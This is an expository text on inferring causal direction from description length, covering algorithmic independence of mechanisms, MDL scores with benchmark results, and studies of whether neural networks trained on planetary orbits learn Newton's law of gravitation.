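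The two models predict different effects from interventions. Marx and Vreeken imagine magically lifting a city into the air, or turning on the heating in every house. If altitude is the cause, lifting a low city raises its chance of being cold from a third to 75%, and heating a city does not change its altitude. If temperature is the cause, warming a cold city lowers its chance of being high from 60% to 20%. We recognize this last prediction as absurd only because we already know something about cities.

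### What observation leaves open

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Under the *causal Markov condition*, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further information about it. Suppose rain wets a road and the wet road slows traffic. If we know whether the road is wet, rain gives no further information about traffic speed. Data can confirm this independence, but it would also hold if both arrows were reversed, or if the wetness of the road caused both the rain and the slow traffic. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and we cannot distinguish them by testing for independence.

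Some causal directions can be inferred from which variables are independent, and under what conditions. If rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, they may be unrelated in general but related on days when the lawn is wet, since a wet lawn without rain points to the sprinkler. Two variables are too few for such a test, because X → Y and Y → X imply no independences. The problem grows with the number of variables. Janzing and Steudel (2009) point out in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* that n variables have n! graphs consistent with every possible joint distribution, or 120 for five variables.

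A *structural causal model* has an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and some noise. Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of question about such a model: which values occur together, what happens if someone sets a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if a variable had been different. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a more general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*. According to the summary in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), observational data do not determine the answers to the second and third kinds of question for almost all structural causal models.

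An exception would be a model whose observational data determine the effects of interventions, which means that every other model with the same observational distribution must also give the same results under intervention (*Neural Causal Abstractions*, 2024). "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the points on a single line drawn across a square. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, without further assumptions, there are no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention.

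The missing information can be large even when the observations are very simple. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures it in bits. One construction has a root variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two layers of variables below it, say ten in each. Every variable in the first layer copies the root. Each variable in the second layer is 1 if the root and all of that variable's direct causes in the first layer are 1, and 0 otherwise. All 21 variables therefore always have the same value, and a very short program describes all the observations.

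Each of the 100 possible arrows between the layers may be present or absent, so 2^100 models produce the same observations, and specifying a typical one takes about 100 bits. As with the gearboxes, preferring short descriptions would mean choosing among these models without evidence. Interventions provide that evidence, because forcing a first-layer variable to 0 also forces its effects in the second layer to 0, while the other second-layer variables still follow the root. Ten such experiments, each repeated often enough, reveal all 100 arrows.

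The construction is extreme because most combinations of values never occur. Emadi shows that if every combination has nonzero probability and the noise terms are independent, anyone who knows the causal graph needs only a constant number of further bits. But that requires knowing the causal directions, which the survey of cities doesn't provide.

### Independent mechanisms

A further assumption is therefore necessary. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, proposed one based on Kolmogorov complexity. They compare the distribution of the cause, P(X), to a source that emits values of X, and the mechanism, P(Y|X), to a machine that turns each value into a value of Y. If nobody adjusted the machine to suit the source, knowing one should not help describe the other. For instance, knowing where people built cities does little to help describe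 how quickly air cools with height. This is the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, which holds that the parts of a causal process do not influence or contain information about one another.

The information that two strings share is their *algorithmic mutual information*,

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. It is the number of bits saved by compressing the strings together. If two people write down the same 1,000 bits, we would normally suspect them of copying. The suspicion fades if the bits turn out to be the binary digits of π. A short program prints these digits, so the two strings share little information despite their length. Like the other equations here, this one holds up to a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine.

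The *algorithmic Markov condition* applies the causal Markov condition to individual strings instead of random variables. Given the shortest description of a string's direct causes, the strings that are not its effects must contain no further information about it. Equivalently, the length of the shortest description of all the strings together equals the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of each string given its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf derive this condition from a model in which a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an independent input.

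This condition alone cannot settle the direction of a single arrow. Marx and Vreeken explain that describing x first and then y takes as many bits as describing y first and then x, provided that the second description can use the shortest program for the first string. The difference between cause and effect appears only when the idea is applied to the mechanisms themselves. Janzing and Schölkopf accept a causal graph only if separate descriptions of its mechanisms make up the shortest description of the joint distribution, a rule that Lemeire and Dirkx had already proposed. If X causes Y, this means that

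K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)).

P(Y) and P(X|Y) also determine the joint distribution, so together their descriptions cannot be shorter than K(P(X,Y)). It follows that

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)).

The right side is at most twice the left, because anyone who has the joint distribution can compute both P(Y) and P(X|Y) from it.

An example from Janzing and Schölkopf shows where the extra bits come from. Let X be the result of a fair coin toss, written as −1 or 1, and let Y be μ + λX plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, the distribution of Y has two humps, one for each result of the toss. In the causal direction, the coin takes almost no bits to describe, and the three numbers μ, λ and σ describe the mechanism.

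In the reverse direction, the distribution of Y needs the same three numbers. The probability that X is 1, given a value y, is

½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)),

which is an S-shaped curve with its centre at μ and a steepness that depends on λ/σ². Separate descriptions therefore need five numbers. If each takes 10 bits, the total is 50 bits in the reverse direction and 30 in the causal one. A process in which Y causes X could produce the same data, but only if the position and steepness of its curve happened to match the two humps. With any other S-shaped curve, the values of Y that go with each value of X would generally no longer follow a normal distribution.

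This coincidence is enough for Janzing and Schölkopf to reject Y → X without considering X → Y. If both directions require a coincidence, they reject both and suspect a hidden common cause, selection bias or a causal loop.

Janzing and Steudel use the same reasoning to defend a method that looks for *additive-noise models*, in which Y = f(X) + E and the noise E is independent of X. For most functions and distributions, data that fit an additive-noise model from X to Y do not fit one from Y to X, so the method selects the direction that fits. One objection is that real mechanisms need not have additive noise, and a different kind of mechanism from Y to X could have produced the data.

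Janzing and Steudel reply that P(Y) could then be worked out from P(X|Y) and a few extra numbers, such as the slope of f at one point. P(Y) and P(X|Y) would thus share nearly all the information in P(Y), which is suspicious if P(Y) is complex but means little if it is simple. The argument fails completely when f is a straight line and both X and the noise are normally distributed, a case in which additive-noise models exist in both directions. P(Y) then has only two parameters, its mean and standard deviation, and both must still be specified when P(X|Y) is known.

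### Ten countries

The survey of cities is also too simple to show a difference, since both models need three numbers. Now suppose a second country has the same climate, but 80% of its cities are high.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 80% |
| Cold, among high cities | 75% | 75% |
| Cold, among low cities | 33% | 33% |
| Cold | 50% | 67% |
| High, among cold cities | 60% | 90% |
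| High, among warm cities | 20% | 60% |

The first three rows describe the cities in the causal direction, where only one number changes, and the last three describe them in the reverse direction, where all three change. With ten countries that differ only in their proportion of high cities, the causal description needs 12 numbers, ten for altitude and two for the mechanism. The reverse description needs 30, three for each country.

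Suppose the survey covers 1,000 cities in each country. The 18 extra numbers take about 90 bits, by the usual approximation of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. They save perhaps 13 bits by fitting noise, so the reverse description is still about 75 bits longer.

The size of the advantage depends on how much changes between countries. If the altitudes had the same distribution everywhere but their effect on temperature varied, the causal description would need 21 numbers and the reverse one would still need 30. If both varied, each description would need 30. The advantage therefore relies on *sparse mechanism shift*, the assumption that only a few mechanisms differ from one environment to another.

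The count is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because temperature could still be the cause if all three of its numbers happened to change in exactly the right way. A suitable code could calculate the 30 numbers from the other 12. The reverse description is longer only because the principle of independent mechanisms requires each mechanism to be described separately.

### Causal structure without identifiability

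Many methods of causal discovery restrict the possible mechanisms until only one graph can fit the data, a property called *identifiability*. Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, study what a learner can do when such restrictions are unrealistic. They allow any joint distribution and assume that the learner has data from several environments but does not know which variables changed or why. The data then cannot identify a graph beyond its Markov equivalence class.

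They compare programs that compute the same distribution in different ways, and select the one that gives the shortest two-part code. If the selected program computes the probability of Y from X, and not the reverse, they say that X *algorithmically causes* Y. This claim is about the selected program, so there is no true graph to compare it with. The definition gives the learner an answer even when the causal direction is not identifiable, but the answer predicts the effects of interventions only if the world is organised like the program.

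Short programs tend to store a mechanism once and use it wherever it applies. Wendong and colleagues give the example of a program that compresses many reports of falling objects. It can store the acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared once and apply it to an apple in Europe and an iron ball in Asia. Gravity differs slightly between the two places, so storing a second value would improve the fit but lengthen the program.

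Their first experiment tested this trade-off. They generated ten observations in each of ten environments. X was a random count drawn from a Poisson distribution, whose average took two, four or seven different values across the environments. Y was X plus normal noise, by the same rule in every environment. The learner already had this rule and the direction from X to Y, and only had to decide how many different distributions to use for X.

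When the learner optimized only for fit to the data, it tended to choose the true number of distributions and sometimes chose more. When it also counted the program's length in bits, it chose fewer if the saving outweighed the loss of fit. With seven true distributions, it tended to choose more of them as the number of observations per environment rose from 5 to 400. The experiment shows that compression leads to the reuse of mechanisms, but it does not test whether compression finds the causal direction.

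The second experiment compared the two directions. In each of five environments, Y was a multiple of X plus noise, and X and the noise were both normally distributed. A linear model from Y to X therefore fits each environment just as well, as Janzing and Steudel's exception implies. The causal direction has 15 parameters across the five environments but only eight different values: three for the variance of X, two for the variance of the noise and three for the multiplier. The reverse parameters, calculated from these, have 11 different values. A code that stores each value once and fits the data exactly therefore stores fewer values in the causal direction.

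With only ten observations per environment, the shortest total description used fewer than the eight true values, so it is not a reliable guide to the number of distinct mechanisms. Wendong and colleagues also show that the preference depends on the code. If a code stores every distribution as a table of the same size, all models are equally long, and minimising the total length is the same as maximising the fit.

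The researchers accept that randomised experiments give more convincing evidence when feasible. They see their method as useful where nobody knows what changed between environments, as in the text used to train language models. They conjecture that these models may learn causal structure because they have to compress so many contexts, but leave open whether the models store and reuse mechanisms in this way.

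### Scores that a computer can calculate

Practical methods replace the uncomputable complexities in the inequality with minimum description lengths, and the true distributions with samples. For the direction X → Y, they add up the description lengths of a model of X, the observed values of X given that model, a model of how Y depends on X, and the observed values of Y given that model and X. They do the same for Y → X and choose the direction with the smaller total.

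The original inequality concerns only distributions, but Marx and Vreeken prove that, for an ideal version of the score, it still holds on average when the bits for the data are added. The expected total is K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) plus the entropy of the joint distribution, which is the average number of bits the data would need even with a perfect model. The entropy is the same in both directions, so it cancels. They warn that the code for the second model must not use the data for the first variable. In the wrong direction, these data contain information about the mechanism, and a code that used it could remove the difference between the two totals.

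Actual codes fall well short of this ideal. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) found that earlier methods did little to measure the complexity of the cause. One of them, LCUBE, assumes that X and Y take the same number of bits. Their method, RDMDL, estimates how many bits it takes to record the values of the cause to a suitable precision. A standard rule for choosing the width of histogram bars sets that precision, so that the code captures the shape of the distribution without recording every chance detail of the sample. For the mechanism, RDMDL fits simple curves and encodes the residuals as Gaussian noise.

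The test used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a benchmark of real pairs of variables in which the cause is already known. The table shows accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well a method's scores separate the pairs in which X is the cause from those in which Y is. An AUROC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The table also shows accuracy on MN-U, a set of artificial pairs.

| Method | AUROC, Tübingen | Accuracy, Tübingen | Accuracy, MN-U |
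|---|---|---|---|
| RDMDL | 82.0% | 71.9% | 6% |
| SLOPE | 80.5% | 73.3% | 7% |
| bQCD | 71.1% | 69.6% | 100% |
| LCUBE | 58.0% | 58.9% | 100% |

The results on real pairs are clearly better than chance, so description length contains information about causal direction. But RDMDL chose the wrong direction in more than a quarter of cases, and its accuracy fell to about 68% with other rules for setting the width of the bars. A method based on additive-noise models was 60.4% accurate.

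The causes in the benchmark tend to take fewer distinct values than the effects, so a method might succeed just by picking the variable with fewer values as the cause. To check for this, Brogueira and Figueiredo tested RDMDL on only the pairs in which both variables take many distinct values, which make up 39% of the benchmark by weight. Its AUROC on these pairs was still 84.5%.

In theory, when the description of the cause alone favours the wrong direction, the description of the mechanism should favour the right one even more strongly. The real pairs did not show this pattern, so the score may work partly for reasons other than the independence of cause and mechanism.

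RDMDL and SLOPE were wrong about almost all the artificial MN-U pairs, which is much worse than guessing. A likely reason is that both methods encode residuals as normal noise of constant size, while the noise in these pairs multiplies the effect instead of adding to it. The wrong direction then consistently had the shorter code. LCUBE got all these pairs right but did little better than chance on the real ones, so success on artificial data is weak evidence that a code suits real data.

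Counting parameters can also mislead. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024) point out that the number of parameters may depend on how the model is written, and that if the models are flexible enough, the best fit is equally good in both directions. They instead give each direction a prior that treats the cause and the mechanism as independent, and compare how probable the data are under each direction. This allows much more flexible models, but it no longer guarantees finding the right direction, and the answer depends on how well the priors match reality.

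### When cause and mechanism are not independent

Even a perfect code would give wrong answers if the assumption of independence were false, or if neither variable caused the other. Most methods for two variables, including RDMDL, assume no hidden common cause. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no variable Z affects both X and Y, with some noise, and only the frequency of Z differs across ten environments. Both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) will then generally change between environments, so the models X → Y and Y → X each need 30 numbers. A model that includes Z needs only 14, ten for the frequency of Z and two each for its effects on X and Y.

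Comparing description lengths could therefore reveal a common cause, but only if the learner considers models that contain one. With a single environment, the model with Z needs five numbers and the others need three, so preferring short descriptions would rule out the true model. A score that compares only X → Y and Y → X will usually choose one of them, even when both are wrong. Marx and Vreeken mention a 2019 method that uses MDL to distinguish a causal link from a hidden common cause.

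Design can also make a mechanism depend on its cause. Janzing and Schölkopf note that if a source and a machine share information, something else must link them, such as an engineer who designed both. In that case X may well cause Y, but the rule for accepting graphs will reject X → Y.

The score can then favour the wrong direction. For example, an amplifier's designer might measure the distribution of input signals and shape the response curve to make all output levels equally common, so that the amplifier uses its full range. If the input distribution takes 100 bits to describe, the response curve takes another 100 because it contains the same information, and separate descriptions in the causal direction take 200 bits. In the reverse direction, the even distribution of outputs takes almost no bits and the curve that converts outputs back to inputs takes 100, for a total of about 100 bits.

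Evolution may produce a similar match between a sense organ and the signals it usually receives. It can also create shared information between things that don't directly affect each other. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two unrelated people, whose genomes are very similar because both are human. Their distant common ancestors caused this similarity. To look for a closer relationship, a researcher has to treat the typical human genome as background information and check what else the two genomes share.

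The amplifier's designer has the background information that explains the match, but someone with only a record of inputs and outputs does not. An experiment would reveal the mistake, because changing the input changes the output, while forcing the output to a different level leaves the input unchanged.

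## Planetary orbits: from forecasts to a law of force

Seventeenth-century astronomers could not experiment on planets, but they still progressed from forecasting planetary motion to explaining it. Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns in the planets' positions, and Isaac Newton later showed that a single force accounts for them. Several research groups have repeated this work with neural networks. Because the correct law is already known, researchers can check whether a network that forecasts orbits well has also found the force.

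### Ellipses and forces

According to Kepler's laws, each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of half the ellipse's length. These laws let Kepler predict positions to within a small fraction of a degree. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) calls this compression, because the laws and a few observations can replace a long table of positions.

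Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, by which a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass, this formula implies Kepler's laws.

Kepler's laws and Newton's law give nearly equal description lengths for planets that hardly attract one another. Suppose eight planets orbit a star in one plane. Kepler's laws need four numbers per planet (the length, elongation and orientation of its ellipse, and its starting place on the ellipse) and one number for the star, which links lengths to periods. Newton's law also needs four numbers per planet (two for starting position and two for starting velocity) and one for the strength of the star's pull. Both use 33 numbers. Newton's law becomes the shorter description only when the data also include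 moons, comets, tides and falling objects, because one formula covers them all.

The accounts also differ in how they handle an intervention. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit with a radius of 1 and a period of one year, and a rocket suddenly raises its speed by 20%. Newton's law implies that the planet will move onto an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1.79 and a period of about 2.4 years. A forecaster who fits an ellipse to past positions and continues the curve will be wrong until enough new positions arrive.

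### A network that forecasts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to forecast orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. To turn positions into *tokens*, the items of a fixed vocabulary, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The dataset contained 20 billion tokens.

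They then trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters to predict each token from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

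This is excellent black-box prediction, but it required little beyond Kepler's laws. The simulation left out the gravitational pull between planets, so every planet followed an exact ellipse.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem and reason that how a network extrapolates from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. If that bias comes from Newtonian mechanics, the network should extrapolate using the quantities that matter in that theory, and their *inductive bias probe* tests whether it does.

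The researchers first chose a candidate world model, which assigns a *state* to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. They then made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. Each data set had its own fixed set of weights, and the answer for each trajectory was the weighted sum of the numbers in its state. The researchers *fine-tuned* (further trained) a separate copy of the transformer on each data set. Finally, all 100 copies predicted answers for the same unseen trajectories.

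The probe checks whether trajectories with similar states get similar answers across the copies. It doesn't score these answers as right or wrong, because several functions of the state may fit the same 100 examples. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple model, called an oracle, on the same data sets but gave it the true states as input. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, it would give two trajectories similar answers whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

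### Five formulas for gravity

In a second test, the researchers trained the transformer to predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force poorly at the others. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and searched for a formula to summarise its predictions.

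This search, called *symbolic regression*, looks for a short formula that reproduces given numbers. It is difficult because there are so many candidates. Ten symbols can form a trillion strings of length 12. PySR, the program that Vafa and colleagues used, keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly alters and recombines them. It scores each formula by how much accuracy it gains over a simpler one, relative to the complexity it adds. MDL makes the same kind of trade-off, but PySR counts symbols and operations instead of bits.

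Vafa and colleagues allowed formulas with up to 20 symbols, built from addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. Newton's law fits easily within these limits. They ran the search on five random samples of the transformer's predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
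| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers applied it to the predictions of an oracle that had the true states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious interpretation, given that the same fine-tuned network produced all five samples, is that no short formula fits its predictions, so the search finds a different accidental match each time. The result is strong evidence that the network did not apply one simple law, but it only weakly supports the claim that the network applied a separate law to each sample.

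The test was also harder for the transformer than for the oracle, which received the masses directly. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, because the star pulls harder on the heavy planet but that planet also resists acceleration more. The orbit therefore contains almost no information about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. To make the task fairer, the researchers gave the transformer two correct force values from each test system, which is enough to determine how the masses affect the force in that system.

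They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In such a pair both bodies visibly move, and the heavier one stays closer to their common centre, so the masses can be inferred from the positions. The search now returned m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but is still wrong. Missing information about mass therefore cannot fully explain the failure.

Three language models available in 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better. The researchers gave them the positions in five solar systems, with ten force values for each system, and asked for the missing values. The prompts did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law, though the formulas it produced were simpler.

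### A walk on a line and a board game

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two systems with a finite number of states. In the first, a walker on a line with five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, but cannot step off either end, and the state is the walker's position. The second is the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the 64 squares. The researchers trained five types of network to predict the next move from the earlier moves. The networks' top predictions were always legal for the walker and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello.

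For these systems, each small data set assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to every state. Suppose the walker starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a fine-tuned network should give them the same label. The sequence "right, right" ends at position 3, so over many data sets its label should match theirs only about half the time. One score measures how consistently the network labels inputs that share a state, and the other measures how well it separates inputs with different states. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Two of the networks in the table, LSTM and Mamba-2, process a sequence by updating an internal memory.

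| Network | Walk: same state | Walk: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

In Othello, the transformer that had learned to predict moves scored no better on the probe than one that started the small tasks from random parameters. Its earlier training still helped with other tasks. For example, it raised accuracy at predicting which player had more pieces on the board from 75% to 96%. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the board.

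The networks tended to wrongly treat different Othello boards alike when the boards allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for separating different boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five types of network showed this gap in both Othello and the walk, where, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

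*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation by tracing how training shapes a transformer's record of each square. If a square affects which moves are legal now, an error about it directly worsens the next prediction, so training corrects the error. If a square matters only later, this direct effect is indistinguishable from zero. Two indirect effects remain, because later predictions draw on earlier internal values and the network applies the same parameters at every move. The network therefore also learns squares that are irrelevant to the next move, but less reliably.

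### Coordinates, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the tokens. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, which starts out random. The lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore initially no more alike than those for two distant bins, and the network has to learn the geometry of space from the data.

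Liu and colleagues used a *linear probe* to examine the trained network that Vafa's group had released. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers reproduces some quantity. The probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network needs accurate positions to compute the distances that determine gravity. Liu and colleagues concede that the network may store positions in some form that a linear probe misses, and its accurate forecasts make this plausible.

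In experiments with simple waves, the geometry improved with more data and worsened with more bins. According to the fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Vafa and colleagues had tried the simplest remedy, which is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and found that it worked less well.

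The reason seems to be that errors accumulate. To forecast many steps ahead, the network uses each prediction as input for the next, so a small error can grow until the simulated planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, networks using ordinary coordinates forecast better than those using bins, whatever the amount of training data.

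This produced accurate forecasts but not yet a Newtonian network. The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues then searched all its layers for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, again with linear probes:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

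At intermediate lengths, the networks gradually became more Keplerian as the number of positions grew.

A standard approximation shows why two positions lead to the force. If the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. For a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' units, with their time step of 0.2, this correction is about 0.04 per step. A network given only two past positions has to get the correction right, which is proportional to the force. A network given 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

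The network with 100 positions forecast better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater robustness to noise. In the approximation, if each position is off by about 0.01, the straight-line part of the forecast is typically off by more than 0.02 after a single step. A fit to 100 positions averages out such errors. A researcher who chose between these networks by forecasting error would therefore have picked the one with ellipses over the one with the force law.

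### What the probes measure

The two groups' results are compatible because their probes measure different things. A linear probe shows that a network contains information about a quantity, while the inductive bias probe shows whether the network relies on that quantity when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues object that many quantities may be readable from the same network, and a linear probe can't identify which of them the network uses. Liu and colleagues applied only linear probes to their own networks, so it remains open whether the network with two positions would pass the inductive bias test.

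Some of the evidence that the network is Newtonian also follows almost automatically from its task. Rearranging the approximation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions, divided by the square of the time step. Any network that predicts the next position accurately and retains the previous two therefore contains the components of the force in a form that a linear probe can read. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so finding it in the network is better evidence. But every simulated star had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force.

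Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's R² means little without two reference values. The *floor* is how well simple inputs already predict the quantity, and the *ceiling* is how well all the available inputs could predict it. On circular orbits of one size, for instance, the force components are exactly proportional to the coordinates, so a probe would find them in any network that stores positions. The floor is lower on elongated orbits, but part of the 0.9 for force in the long-memory network may still come from position alone.

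The labels "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" can also overlap. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that language models forecasting physical systems contain features that track the systems' energy. For a planet orbiting a given star, energy per unit of mass depends only on the length of its ellipse's long axis, so a feature that tracks energy in a network trained on orbits would fit either label.

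A model can encode the current state perfectly and still predict wrongly how it will change. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a world model *faithful* if its encoding preserves the whole state and its prediction from the encoded current state matches the encoding of the real next state. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, they added noise to the predictions of an otherwise exact model. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but control of the pole got worse.

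They found the same problem in TD-MPC2, a system that learns to control simulated devices. When trained on images of the cart and pole, it performed well although its internal forecasts were almost useless. The parts that estimate rewards and choose actions had compensated for the poor forecasts. Performance fell sharply when they removed these parts and planned with the learned dynamics alone.

Evidence is mixed on whether networks trained on board games use the board that a probe reads. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers located a linear record of the board inside an Othello transformer and edited it. The edits changed the network's predicted moves, so the record had a causal role. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the probed board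 and a chess network's predicted moves. Training the network to support such a probe made its predictions hardly any more reliable.

The inductive bias probe has its own weaknesses. Its scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning. As the number of examples per data set increases from 10 to 100 to 500, the Othello transformer's score for agreement within a state falls from 0.86 to 0.70 to 0.58, and its score for separating states rises from 0.36 to 0.62 to 0.85. A researcher must also supply the candidate world model, so the probe can reject Newtonian mechanics without identifying what the network learned instead.

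The strongest objection to the result with two positions is that the choice of two relied on knowledge that someone studying an unknown system wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that Newton's equations are *second order*, which means that position and velocity together determine the future motion. Two successive positions supply both.

A preference for simplicity might replace this knowledge. A single position gives no velocity, so a learner that sought the shortest memory compatible with good forecasts could arrive at two positions without having that number specified. But the shorter memory would make its forecasts somewhat worse, and the forecasting task doesn't determine how much worse is acceptable. Liu and colleagues expect a network with the right mechanism to cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their experiments don't test this, but a sudden push on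 the planet, like the one from the rocket, would be a natural test.

### Building Newton's laws into the network

An older line of work gives the learner more physics from the start. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used NASA's record of the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their model was a *graph network*, in which each body is a node and an edge connects each pair of bodies. They trained it on 30 years of data at half-hour intervals and kept three further years for validation.

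The researchers built Newton's second and third laws into their model, leaving it to learn only the forces between bodies and the bodies' masses. For every pair of bodies, a small neural network takes the displacement between them and outputs a vector. The model applies this vector as a force to one body and its exact opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the forces on each body and divides the sum by an adjustable number, which plays the role of the body's mass, to get the acceleration, as in Newton's second law. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not favour any direction in space.

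The trained network predicted accelerations well, but its simulated orbits drifted from the real ones after several months. Its mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. PySR then searched for a formula to replace the small neural network, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Newton's law of gravitation scored best among more than 100 million formulas.

The researchers put this formula into the graph network and fitted the masses again. The average error fell to 1.6%, and the simulated orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. Even before this refitting, the formula made better forecasts than the neural network from which PySR derived it, because the preference for a short formula had removed some of the network's errors. Simplicity therefore improved both the forecasts and the account of the mechanism here.

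The masses of Mercury and Venus remained uncertain because neither planet has moons or noticeably affects the motion of the other bodies. The data therefore contain little information about these masses, and a preference for simplicity cannot supply it.

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had introduced the method on simulated data. In the same year, Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark published another approach, the AI Physicist, which uses description length during learning itself. It learns from the paths of objects through simulated worlds where different forces act in different regions. It fits several small theories rather than one large model, and each theory specialises in the region where it predicts best. It then shortens the theories by replacing fitted numbers with nearby integers or fractions where this reduces the description length. It typically recovered such numbers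 exactly, which is impressive, but this was partly because the laws of the test worlds contained simple numbers.

The studies of orbits differ greatly in how much they assumed:

| Study | What the researchers built in | What the network had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Nothing about physics | Geometry, motion and force | Accurate forecasts, no consistent law |
| Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Continuous coordinates, one star mass | A rule for continuing the orbit | Parameters of the ellipse |
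| Liu and colleagues, 2 positions | The same, and that only the last two positions matter | How position determines the next step | The force, but no formula for it |
| Lemos and colleagues | Forces between pairs, Newton's second and third laws, symmetries of space | How force depends on distance and mass, and the masses themselves | Newton's formula |

The graph network's greatest advantage may be that its designers reserved one part of it for the force before training began, so PySR could work on that part alone. Someone who examines an ordinary transformer first has to find out whether any part of it represents the force. Lemos and colleagues made a further assumption when they chose PySR's operations, leaving out the sines and cosines that appear throughout the formulas from Vafa's transformer.

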